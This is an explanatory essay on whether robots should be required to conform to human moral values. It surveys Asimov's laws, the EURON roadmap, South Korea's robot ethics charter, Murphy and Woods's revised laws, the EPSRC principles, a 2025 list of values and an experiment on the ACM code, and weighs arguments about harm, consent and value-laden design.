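# Whether robots should be required to conform to human moral values, from design to deployment

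## What does it mean to require that robots conform to human moral values?

To require that robots conform to human moral values is to demand that robots, and the people who make and use them, respect what humans hold to be worth protecting, such as dignity, privacy and safety. The requirement applies from design and manufacture through release, updates and use to scrapping. The idea predates the machines themselves. In a 1942 short story, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws: a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the first two. The word "roboethics" is about two decades old, according to *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), the outcome of a 2023 seminar of roboticists,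 philosophers and social scientists. Since then, research networks, standards bodies, philosophers and parliaments have written their own demands, which are not all the same.

### What a robot is, and why a body matters

The usual definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. In ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) a robot is a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means that motors or some other source of power move it. Autonomy is the ability to carry out intended tasks on the basis of the machine's current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in, and it comes in degrees. The December 2025 draft of the next edition, also titled ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the definition word for word. (In medical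 ethics "autonomy" means something else, a person's right to decide for himself, so a highly autonomous robot can easily be bad for the autonomy of its user.)

The definition does not require a robot to be intelligent or have a human shape. A motorised feeding aid counts as a robot even if it contains no AI, but a chatbot, a voice assistant or a mechanical arm that a person steers from a distance does not.

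The plainest reason to limit the requirement to machines with bodies is that they can exert physical force. Araiza-Illan and colleagues give the example of a pizza-delivery robot on a pavement, which can endanger pedestrians with pushchairs, children on their own and people who move with difficulty. A robot also takes up room even when switched off, whereas a dissatisfied user can uninstall an app. In a home, it occupies a space that outsiders seldom enter. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, singles out robots that work in such private spaces and can send sensitive data out of them. People also tend to treat a machine that moves by itself, apparently towards a goal, as something close to a social being. The ethicist Jana Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, adds that physical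 presence can raise people's expectations of responsiveness and care.

The Regulatory Review's *Robots Are People Too…Maybe* (2019) reports legal scholar Ignacio Cofone's view that embodiment is not essential when regulators assign rights and responsibilities, because smart thermostats, trading algorithms and Siri all affect the world without a physical presence. He may well be right about who should pay for damage. But his examples do not address how a body changes what can go wrong, since a trading algorithm can ruin someone financially but cannot knock them over or keep them company.

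### The man who refuses his medicine

An older man lives at home with a care robot. Every morning it brings him a tablet his doctor prescribed and reminds him to take it. One morning he refuses. He is in his right mind and gives no reason. The robot can press him, by asking again or explaining the risks. It can leave him alone, or it can tell his doctor.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, described a laboratory version of this robot in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They programmed Nao, a humanoid robot, to find the patient, bring the medicine, remind him to take it, and e-mail an overseer if necessary. The overseer, typically a physician, first enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine should do, and how soon the harm could occur or the good would be lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each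 possible action would satisfy or violate its duties to secure the benefit of the medicine, prevent harm, and respect the patient's autonomy. It reminds the patient once the balance of duties favours doing so, and e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

Much therefore depends on the figures, which a doctor supplies. The three duties also omit privacy, although a message to the doctor discloses what a man has done in his own kitchen. Araiza-Illan and colleagues give a longer list: robots must respect dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety, and should promote trust, justice, accountability and sustainability. Most of these values are relevant to the man's refusal. Pressing him may protect his health but compromise his autonomy, and perhaps his dignity if the robot keeps at it. Saying nothing may protect his autonomy and dignity but endanger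 his health. A message to the doctor may save his life but end his trust in the robot. The seminar's participants deliberately did not rank the values, so their list does not give the robot the order of priority it lacks. A value such as privacy cannot determine what the robot should do here until somebody turns it into a norm, a rule for a kind of situation, such as "never report a single missed dose" or "report every missed dose of a heart drug within the hour".

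A robot nurse could be designed to do what a decent human nurse would do, but Laakasuo and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. In a field study with 30 people and four experiments with 2,150 participants in all, people read stories in which a doctor orders a nurse, human or robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants accepted this more readily from the human nurse. Forced medication is much harsher than nagging, and participants were judging stories, not events on a real ward. Still, if people hold robots to a different standard, copying good human conduct will not always satisfy them.

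### Ethics in the machine and ethics in the people

Peter Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, distinguished three things that people mean by "ethics in robotics": the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. The example of the man in his kitchen involves all three. The first is the rule that the robot follows when he refuses. The second includes the company's decision to make reporting to the doctor the default setting and the daughter's decision to leave it on. The third concerns whether he does anything wrong if he loses his temper and kicks the robot.

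Machine ethics usually refers to attempts to build moral limits or moral reasoning into the robot itself. Robot ethics, or roboethics, is the ethics of those who design, make, sell and use robots. Writers use these labels inconsistently, and some use "robot ethics" for both. The requirement that robots conform to human moral values covers both, and it applies to the treatment of robots mainly where that treatment affects people.

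Asaro wanted a single framework for all three, which he saw as aspects of one problem: how to distribute moral responsibility across a system of humans and machines. If the robot leaves the man alone and he has a stroke, inspecting its software will not show who set the threshold, who approved it or who told the family to rely on it. Asaro also warned that people may be tempted to treat robots as moral agents too early, because they could then avoid responsibility for what they do through them. Even where a robot learns its own rules, he argued, the designer of the learning method is responsible for how well it works.

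### Four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguished four levels of ethics in machines, counting software as well as hardware.

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders even if no one built any ethics into it.

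An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety, built into its design. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield gives the example of a robot that stops when it detects a person in front of it.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information about a situation, apply general principles to it, and work out a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. The Andersons' Nao robot is a modest example because it weighs three duties but chooses among only a few actions.

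A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and has features such as consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. No robot is a full ethical agent. Winfield knew of none in 2015, and in 2026 Sedlakova held that AI lacks the moral understanding, consciousness, responsibility and lived experience that moral agency requires.

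It is hard to say exactly which robots count as explicit agents. Winfield's team built a robot that simulates the consequences of each possible action and selects one by fixed rules for minimising harm. He counts it as an explicit agent because it can be said to reason about ethics. He also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot depart from its rules or justify a decision afterwards. It would therefore fail the test that Moor thought most credible for judging a robot's ethical competence, which is to ask it for justifications. Moor preferred this test because humans disagree too much among themselves for their answers to serve as the standard.

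Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker kinds are not agents at all. Even if that is true, robots can still be required to conform to moral values, just as a bridge can be required to meet a building code without understanding it. Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* argues for what it calls "paraethics", the view that robots may never belong to the moral community as agents, but that there is still an urgent need to make their behaviour approximate to acceptable human behaviour. If robots are not agents, however, the duty to conform can only belong to the people behind them.

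### Whom the requirement binds, what must conform, and how strictly

Asimov's laws are addressed to robots, but members of the European Parliament took them to apply to designers, producers and operators because, they reasoned, nobody can convert the laws into machine code. In the charter annexed to their resolution, they asked that a code of conduct treat humans, not robots, as the responsible agents. The EPSRC principles, which a group of British academics wrote in 2010, also make people responsible. Under the Parliament's model licence, users may not turn a robot into a weapon, and they should consider the privacy of others, which includes switching off video monitors during intimate procedures. Sellers have duties too, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues want companies to be open about what their products can and cannot do. A salesman who overstates what a robot can do, for example by promising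 a man's daughter that it "makes sure he takes his tablets", does wrong before anyone has used the robot.

A requirement to conform could apply to a robot's outcomes, its behaviour, its reasons for acting or the process of designing it, and a robot can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. Suppose a robot that reminds a man to take his tablets falls silent after his first refusal because its loudspeaker has failed, and he misses one tablet without harm. The outcome and behaviour are both acceptable, but the robot did not stop out of respect for his wishes. Moor distinguishes a machine that acts according to ethics from one that acts from ethics. The European Parliament's model licence for designers concerns process. Under the licence, designers should take dignity, autonomy, freedom and justice into account before, during and after design, and obtain a favourable opinion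 from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. A company could do all of this and still sell a robot that hurts someone.

An example from Asaro shows why outcomes alone may not satisfy people. A hospital has several dying patients and one dose left of a life-saving drug. It could use dice, an ethical rule or a robot to decide who gets the dose, and the choice has moral weight whichever method it uses. Tossing a coin might be the fairest way, or it might be unethical if whoever tossed it never considered what was at stake, even though the same patient could live in both cases.

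The requirement can also vary in strength, from an ideal to a professional code, a technical standard or a law. The Parliament describes its code for engineers as voluntary, and ISO standards are voluntary too. Asaro expected legal requirements to be what first compels engineers to build ethical robots. He welcomed this because courts can settle who is responsible even if philosophers haven't agreed on a moral theory. A law must also be more exact than an ideal. It is easy to endorse "respect the patient's autonomy" as an ideal, but before it can work as a law, someone has to decide how many reminders a robot may give a patient.

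| Version | Whom it binds | What must conform | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws | The robot | Behaviour and outcomes | Absolute, within the fiction |
| The Andersons, in Scientific American | The robot, through its programmers | Reasons for acting | Research proposal |
| European Parliament, charter of 2017 | Engineers, ethics committees, designers, users | Design process and conduct in use | Voluntary code, model licences |
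| Asaro | Designers, makers, users | Chiefly outcomes: no harm | Law |

Some well-known disagreements shrink once we distinguish the different versions of the requirement. The Parliament's members thought Asimov's laws impossible to program, while the Andersons programmed an ethical principle into a robot. They can both be right, because the Andersons also reject Asimov's laws and their principle covers only one task. Similarly, Sedlakova denies that AI systems are moral agents, while Moor wants ethical robots but says that making them full moral agents is aiming too high, at least for now.

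Other disagreements are real. Moor thinks that people who aim only for implicit agents settle for too little. Someone who puts human responsibility first might prefer an implicit agent for the man and his tablets. The robot would remind him twice, then stop, and give his doctor a weekly record, as he had agreed in advance, without weighing any considerations itself. The Scientific American article supports Moor's position for the one task it covers, but the Andersons hold that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. They evidently thought a refused tablet was not such a case. Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems were less sure. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), they described Annie, an elderly woman who refuses her medicine from a care robot, and asked the public what the robot may do, depending on how serious the health consequences are.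 They wrote that if the answers varied widely, each user might need to tune such a robot substantially before it starts work.

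## What have the main codes of robot ethics demanded?

Codes of robot ethics set out broad duties and are seldom meant to settle a case like Annie's. They differ most in who bears those duties. Asimov placed them on the robot, but nearly every serious code since then has placed them on the people who design, sell and use robots.

### Asimov's laws as real rules

Asimov's three laws cover harm, obedience and self-protection. He later added a law that forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm, as the Italian roboticist Veruggio recounts in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*.

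In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and the physical sciences (the EPSRC) and one for the arts and humanities, brought together roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists to discuss what rules real robots need. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), the group's text as later published in a journal, calls Asimov's laws a useful starting point but rejects them as rules. A robot cannot know every way in which a human might come to harm, and it cannot understand every order when people themselves misunderstand instructions. Asimov's own stories are full of loopholes. Most importantly, the group argued, the laws treat robots as if they were people, when any real law has to bind the humans who design and use them.

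In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), the computer scientist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods had already argued much the same, adding that robots could not reliably recognise a human being or follow an open-ended conversation. Language models have since removed much of the difficulty with conversation, but better software does not answer the objection about whom the laws bind. Murphy and Woods observed that after an accident, people see the robot as a device and look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it.

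### Sanremo and the EURON roadmap

Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and formally proposed it in early 2004, at the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo, Italy. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes among roboticists: some thought their work was purely technical and carried no moral responsibility, some cared about immediate questions of good and bad, and some worried about long-term matters such as the gap between rich and poor countries.

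The World Robot Declaration, issued in Fukuoka, Japan, on 25 February 2004, consists of three expectations for the next generation of robots: that they will be partners to human beings, help people physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. These are hopes about robots and assign no duties to people.

The EURON roadmap of 2006 was more definite about its audience. Its subject was, in Veruggio's words, "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users". The roadmap came out of a workshop in Genoa funded by EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, and more than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to it. The participants looked about ten years ahead and thought it premature to discuss robots with consciousness, free will or a sense of dignity. They also declined to call the result a declaration of principles, because the workshop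 had no authority to issue one.

Even so, the full text that EURON (2006) circulated lists 13 "principles to be followed in Roboethics". Among them are human dignity, justice, informed consent, privacy, respect for cultural diversity, the sharing of benefits and responsibility towards the biosphere. An engineer would struggle to tell from such headings whether her robot passes. The recommendations for humanoid robots are much easier to check. Veruggio wanted standards committees to work out rules under which:

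- operators can limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly;
- hardware and software keys prevent illegal use;
- a recorder like an aircraft's black box documents what the robot did;
- every robot has a serial number, as cars do;
- encryption protects the sensitive data that a robot needs or gathers.

EURON also sorted ethical instruments by how firmly they bind. A recommendation is advice without legal or moral force, a convention binds the states that ratify it, and a law is enforceable in court. By that measure, the roadmap is a set of recommendations. EURON warned that a code takes effect only under certain conditions, such as engineers being free to choose an alternative, transparent procedures and periodic review.

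### The South Korean charter

In March 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a Robot Ethics Charter that was meant to go further than advice among professionals. The ministry planned to finish it that year. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reported that it would include ethics for users and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. According to a summary in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007), it would also contain guidelines on the ethical standards engineers should program into robots. Reuters described a 12-member task force, including scientists, doctors and psychologists, whose charter would protect humans from harm and robots from abuse. On these accounts, the charter would have covered makers, users and, through their programming, the robots themselves.

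The legal version was narrower. The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) defined the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use intelligent robots, intended to prevent harms such as the "destruction of social order" and to ensure that robots improve human life. The definition contains nothing about abuse of robots. Under Article 18, the government "may" enact a charter but does not have to.

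*The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020) still listed South Korea's robot ethics charter as a draft 13 years after the announcement. The draft has seven chapters, with provisions on human dignity, data handling, human control, the purposes robots may serve, and the division of responsibility. The 2024 version of a decree under the act, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2024), still has articles on the charter's content and on a robot ethics advisory committee. The government has since turned to broader codes. In August 2026, Money Today (2026) reported on draft ethics principles for AI in general, which revise guidelines from 2020 partly because of "physical AI", or AI that acts through machines. These draft principles place duties on users as well as providers.

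Hwang and Park find it ironic that South Korea has been developing an armed robot for its border with North Korea since 2006, even though its ethics charters contain suitable provisions against lethal AI weapons. They suggest that this may be because the charters are not compulsory. The example is weaker evidence against codes than it looks, since work on the robot began before the ministry announced its charter, and a draft charter is not binding. It does show that a government commits itself to little by drafting a code.

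### Three laws for people who deploy robots

Murphy and Woods kept the format of Asimov's laws but changed their content. They distinguished functional morality, a robot's own ability to make moral decisions, from operational morality, which ties a robot's actions to the decisions of those who build, commission and handle it. Asimov's laws assume that robots have functional morality, and Murphy and Woods wanted laws that would work without it.

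Their replacement for the ban on harm forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They had in mind colleagues such as the Carnegie Mellon University team that set out in 1995 to cross the United States in a self-driving car without getting all the permits, and had to stop in Kansas. They complained that some research groups would sooner ask forgiveness than permission. They wanted robots to carry recorders and to behave sensibly when they lose a radio signal, and they wanted developers to have a safety plan. They also suggested that developers ask themselves what a panel of experts would say about their professionalism if it wrote about their robot after an accident.

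They proposed replacing obedience with a requirement that a robot respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles". A robot might ignore a hacker, and might politely ask for a superior's confirmation when somebody gives an order beyond his authority. In the case of the man who refuses his tablet, his doctor could change the dose through the robot, but a neighbour could not.

The law on self-protection became a demand that a robot have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand control over smoothly to a person or another machine. Bomb-disposal robots depend on a remote operator, who may be tired and works with a time delay. Murphy and Woods compared this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. Engineers have known since the 1960s how to make software block a dangerous move, but the extra sensors cost money. The law can also limit human control,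 as when a pilot may be unable to override some automatic commands because there is too little time to react.

Of Murphy and Woods's laws, only the one on deployment has a human as its grammatical subject. The others have to bind designers, because a robot cannot give itself autonomy or decide whose orders count. As Murphy and Woods noticed, rules that make humans responsible therefore require more capable robots than most people had in 2009. The law on deployment has a different weakness. It requires people to meet the highest ethical standards without stating any, so it can only be as good as the standards that already exist for the robot.

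### The five EPSRC principles

The British group of 2010 addressed five principles to designers, builders and users of robots, giving each one a semi-legal wording, a plainer wording for the public and a commentary. Boden and colleagues describe the principles as a "living document", meant to inform debate rather than serve as hard-and-fast law.

Principle 1 forbids designing robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national security". The exception lets armies order such robots. The commentary compares robots with knives and guns, which have several uses and which most societies control but do not ban. The group knew that the rule would cost the industry some business, but thought the public would not accept robots as safe in civil society without it.

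According to principle 2, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and people should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. The commentary discusses a robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. Its makers must weigh the medical benefit against the person's right to privacy and to control their own life, including by refusing treatment. They should keep data only for a limited time and might provide an off-switch. Owners also have duties. For example, a parent who buys a robot for a child to play with may have to supervise the child.

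Principle 3 treats robots as products that should be designed using processes that assure their safety and security. The group wanted standards and tests like those for toys and household appliances, along with protection against hackers. It also considered whether owners may equip a robot to defend itself against thieves and vandals, for example with electric shocks. It deleted a phrase that would have allowed this and concluded that no robot should be "armed" to protect itself, which by its own account goes further than existing law.

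Under Principle 4, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The group did not want to forbid all illusion, because a robot toy can give pleasure and some companionship to people who cannot keep a pet. But it worried that once owners became attached to the toy, the manufacturer could claim that it had needs or desires and charge for them. It therefore proposed that anyone who owns or meets a robot should be able to find out what it really is, perhaps through a visible barcode or a public database. The group found this principle the hardest to phrase and admitted that putting it into practice would need more thought.

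Principle 5 requires that people can find out who is legally responsible for any robot. In Britain, the state registers the keeper of every car, but cat and dog owners do not have to register. The group thought cars were the better model for robots. A register might cover all robots, or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as those that roam outdoors or work in hospitals. Or each robot could come with a searchable online licence naming its maker and the person who acquired it. An injured person would then know whom to approach first, though courts could still divide the blame between designer and user.

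The group meant the principles to protect the field's reputation as well as the public. In seven accompanying messages to fellow roboticists, it worried that irresponsible colleagues could leave nobody listening to roboticists, as it thought had happened to researchers on genetically modified crops. It also promised to contact journalists who print errors.

### Law or ethics?

In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2017) agreed with the general direction of the principles but thought that they blurred the difference between law and ethics. He pointed out that an act can be legal but unethical, or ethical but illegal. He saw two bad consequences: readers may treat a legal duty as optional when they could be punished for ignoring it, and a list that mostly repeats the law has little room for ethical demands that go beyond it. Principle 1, for instance, leaves robotic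 weapons to states, roughly as European law already does with weapons of war.

He is right about the wording of principle 2, because nobody may obey the law only "as far as is practicable". The version for the general public omits that phrase, so the semi-legal version is, oddly, the weaker of the two. The commentary speaks of balancing a robot's performance against protective laws, as though the laws were negotiable. A charitable reader could defend the phrase on a ground the commentary doesn't give, that the designer of a robot that learns can never guarantee what it will do, and can only make unlawful behaviour as unlikely as is practicable. Splitting the principle would make it clearer. A company would then learn that the law limits what its care robot may send to the hospital, whatever the company prefers, and, separately, that the robot ought to send less than the law allows if the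 patient hates being watched.

Principle 4 is a harder case for Müller. He accepts that sellers already have a legal duty not to deceive buyers for money, and that, when he wrote, no law forbade passing a robot off as a living thing. The principle therefore makes an ethical demand beyond the law, as does the refusal to arm robots in the commentary on principle 3. Müller also doubts that people would often mistake a robot for a living being, given the state of the hardware. But this misses part of the group's worry, since a lonely man can know that his robot dog is a machine and still believe that it suffers when he does not pay for an upgrade. Müller's objection still holds in part, because a toy maker who reads principle 4 cannot tell which kinds of deception could break the law and which would only be wrong.

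### The 2025 list of values

The EPSRC group wrote five rules of conduct. Fifteen years later, Araiza-Illan and colleagues started instead from eight values, including dignity and sustainability, and applied them from a robot's design to its recycling or disposal. They derived three further requirements from these values.

| Group | Value or requirement | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to people | Dignity | Respect the inherent worth of everyone whom a robot may affect |
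| | Autonomy | Support people in acting on their own interests and aspirations, alone and together |
| | Privacy | Let adults and children decide who receives sensitive information about them |
| | Safety | Expose nobody to serious threats to life, health or well-being |
| To promote | Trust | Give those affected good reason to believe that a robot fits their legitimate interests |
| | Justice | Make robots behave in ways that all affected have sufficient reason to accept, even when they lose out |
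| | Accountability | Ensure that somebody answers for bad outcomes |
| | Sustainability | Protect ecosystems, and society and the economy with them |
| Derived | Transparency | Give all relevant parties access to the available information about a robot |
| | Understandability | Explain a robot's behaviour in terms that those parties can follow |
| | Predictability | Supply what people need in order to anticipate what a robot will do |

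The definition of trust requires customers to have good reason for their confidence, so a company cannot satisfy it just by making them feel confident. Whether that confidence is justified may depend on whom one asks. A factory's owner and its assembly-line workers, for example, can disagree sharply over whether a new robot serves their interests.

The list includes sustainability and justice, which the five EPSRC principles don't mention, so it is broader than they are and closer to EURON's 13. Justice covers, for instance, the mines that supply a robot's materials and the cleaner whose job the robot takes. On privacy, the seminar's participants cite a case in which a robot vacuum cleaner filmed someone using the bathroom and people at the robot company then spread the footage on social media. They also point out that the derived requirements have limits. If a robot in a public place is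 fully predictable, passers-by may find it easier to abuse, so designers have to decide how predictable it should be to each group of people.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledge that the participants who agreed on these values mostly represent the Global North and research settings that are "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They also left legal questions aside. The participants' widespread agreement is some evidence that roboticists and philosophers can accept the same values, but hardly any evidence that people elsewhere would choose them. This matters because the participants expect companies to design robots in WEIRD countries and deploy them in others.

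### Do codes change what people do?

Codes of ethics would be of limited use if engineers behaved the same way without them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code affects the decisions of people who write software. The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a professional society that adopted its first code in 1972 and revised it in 2018.

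The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and faced 11 dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data, honesty to customers and the duty to report wrongdoing. Most of the dilemmas were adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. A control group of 34 students and 56 professionals read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

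The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the code nor spent half a minute on the company's page. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced emissions only when it detected an official test. In that dilemma, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 in the control group.

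The experiment has limits as evidence about robot codes. It concerned software, and participants reported what they would do in a story, without pressure from a boss or deadline. The control group had also read that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no guidance. The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On one question about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code picked the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In other fields, several earlier studies found fewer unethical decisions where people had a code, while others found no effect.

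Knowing about a real case may work better. In the study by McNamara and colleagues, nineteen students mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of them was willing to write the test-evading software. This does not prove that the story changed their minds, because students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways. But it fits the suggestion in *Beyond Asimov* that developers should imagine the report on their own accident.

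A code can also have effects that an experiment of this kind would miss. Volkswagen's engineers did object to the software, but to managers rather than the authorities. McNamara and colleagues note that a code can give employees a reason to refuse an order, which is most useful to someone who already knows the order is wrong. Codes can also reach companies through technical standards. The EPSRC principles are now part of BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, so a hospital that wants them followed can ask for the standard when it buys a robot, even if the robot's engineers have never read the principles.

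## Is there a good case for the requirement?

A hospital that insists on BS 8611 when it buys a robot wants the robot to meet moral as well as technical demands. The case for requiring this of every robot starts from the facts that robots can do harm, that some people cannot avoid them, and that designers make choices on other people's behalf. Each of these facts supports only part of what the codes demand.

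### Harm that nobody can undo

The argument from physical harm runs as follows:

1. A robot can injure or kill someone before any person has time to intervene.
2. No compensation or software update can undo a death or restore a lost limb.
3. People who expose others to harm of this kind must take care beforehand to prevent it.
4. Therefore, the people who make and use robots must secure protection against such harm before the robots reach anyone.

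The mathematician Norbert Wiener similarly argued in 1960 that if we cannot readily interfere with a machine after starting it, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want (cited in Chen and Xie, *The Alignment Target Problem*, 2026). The premises are hard to reject, but they support only a requirement that machines be safe. They also apply to chainsaws and lifts, which we make acceptable with guards, training and inspections, without drawing up a list of values.

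Unlike a chainsaw, a robot may have to choose whom to protect. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) describes a hypothetical rescue robot after an accident at a nuclear power plant. Radiation limits how long the robot can work and it can carry only so much, so it may have to choose between a badly injured worker far away and a less badly injured one nearby. An instruction to keep people safe doesn't specify which worker to help first. Somebody has to set the robot's priorities before the accident, and setting them is a moral decision.

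### People who cannot easily refuse

The next argument is about consent:

1. It is easier to justify exposing people to a risk or a nuisance if they have agreed to it and can withdraw.
2. Many people near robots, such as pedestrians, hospital patients and warehouse workers, never agreed to be there on those terms and can leave only at a high cost.
3. Anyone who imposes something on people without their agreement owes them treatment that they could reasonably accept.
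4. Therefore, those who put robots among such people owe them more than they owe a willing customer.

This argument supports more of the values usually listed than the argument from harm does, because being watched or pestered by a machine is an imposition even if nobody gets hurt. But it does not apply equally to all robots. Someone who buys a robot lawnmower has agreed to most of what it does, although the neighbours have not agreed to its noise early in the morning.

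A right to refuse robots, which a critic might propose instead of the requirement, would protect only some people. On a ward with enough nurses, a patient who can send the robot away and ask for a human nurse may need little further protection, but a pedestrian cannot opt out of a delivery robot that shares her pavement. The duty to offer this choice is also itself a moral requirement, because it rests on respect for people's autonomy.

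### Do robots have values built into them?

Robohub's *What should a robot do?* describes a delivery robot that needs a lift already occupied by someone in a wheelchair. If the robot asks the passenger to get out, its designer has put the delivery ahead of the passenger. If it waits, someone upstairs gets the delivery late. A rule of "first come, first served" is less impartial than it sounds, because waiting is harder on someone who cannot take the stairs. The designer has to pick some behaviour, and leaving the matter out of the program is also a choice. Greenstein, Papapetrou and Mochaourab argue in *Embedding Human Values into Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that technologies in general are value-laden, even when we try to make them neutral.

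The argument for the requirement is then:

1. Every workable design favours some interests or values over others.
2. People who make such choices for others should be able to justify them morally.
3. Therefore, designers owe a moral justification for their designs, even if they never thought about values.

Philosophers disagree about whether machines themselves can embody values. According to Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and, as a result, using it properly promotes that value. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to prevent floods and it does. A bread knife does not embody killing, even though a murderer can use one, because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being because using it does not promote well-being, despite its designers' intentions.

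Van de Poel later extended this account to AI systems, including robots. He distinguishes the values that designers intend, the values that the design embodies, and the values that people realise when they use it. These can differ. For example, people can misuse a sound design and do harm. A robot that learns may also change its behaviour until it no longer promotes a value that its designers built in, which Van de Poel calls "disembodying" the value. He suggests that designers limit how far such a robot can adapt, or else monitor it and redesign it when necessary.

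Joseph Pitt, another philosopher of technology, replies that artefacts are neutral and only people have values. On this view, the engineers valued safety and the dike merely holds back water. He and van de Poel would agree about the bread knife, and it is hard to think of an observation that could settle their disagreement about the dike.

Van de Poel's account also fits awkwardly with the claim that machines carry values "whether or not anyone intends it". Suppose a hospital's robots keep turning wheelchair users out of lifts because their designers never thought about wheelchairs. On his account, the robots do not embody disrespect, since nobody designed them for it. He acknowledges that such verdicts can look mistaken, but answers that once a bad effect occurs systematically, the designers have a duty to redesign the machine. Other philosophers would drop the condition about intention.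 He objects that the bread knife would then embody killing after all, and that most objects would embody far too many values, because people can misuse almost anything.

The argument for the requirement assumes only that designs affect people differently and that designers can often foresee how, so it doesn't depend on machines having values. Pitt could accept this. If only people have values, then people must justify the design, and most codes already give them that duty.

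Manufacturers can appeal to neutrality by saying that they only make the tool and its users decide what to do with it. This defence is reasonable for someone who sells bread knives but much weaker for someone who sells autonomous robots, because autonomy transfers decisions from the user to the designer. For example, a nurse who sends a robot upstairs with blood samples doesn't decide what it should do when it meets a wheelchair user in the lift.

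### Are safety standards and the law enough?

A sceptic can accept that designers must justify their choices and still see no need for a separate moral requirement:

1. The law already forbids dangerous products, and in many countries it also protects privacy and prohibits discrimination.
2. Whatever the law leaves open is either trivial or something on which people may reasonably differ.
3. Therefore, a further requirement would either repeat the law or impose somebody's opinion.

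Some critics of machine ethics similarly think that the whole field is misconceived and that safety engineering should replace it.

The best reply is that many of the questions the law leaves open are important and have better and worse answers. A care robot could remind a man to take his tablet forty times a day without injuring him and probably without breaking any law, but few people would call that acceptable. As Müller pointed out about the EPSRC principles, an act can be legal and still unethical. Safety engineering also leaves moral questions open, because it can make the rescue robot's motors and sensors reliable but cannot settle which injured worker the robot should help first.

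A sceptic who says that the law is enough also accepts that robots should conform to some moral values, and disagrees only about who should write them down. Legislators protect privacy because people value it, and Greenstein and colleagues examine how far the law itself requires technology to embody human values. The sceptic is right that a company which obeys the law has already met much of the requirement, and an ethics review that tests the brakes a second time wastes money.

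### Too vague, too slow, too cheap

Another objection is that it would be unfair to punish engineers for violating the requirement. It is fair to enforce a rule only if the people it binds can tell in advance whether they are complying, and no engineer can tell this from an instruction like "respect dignity".

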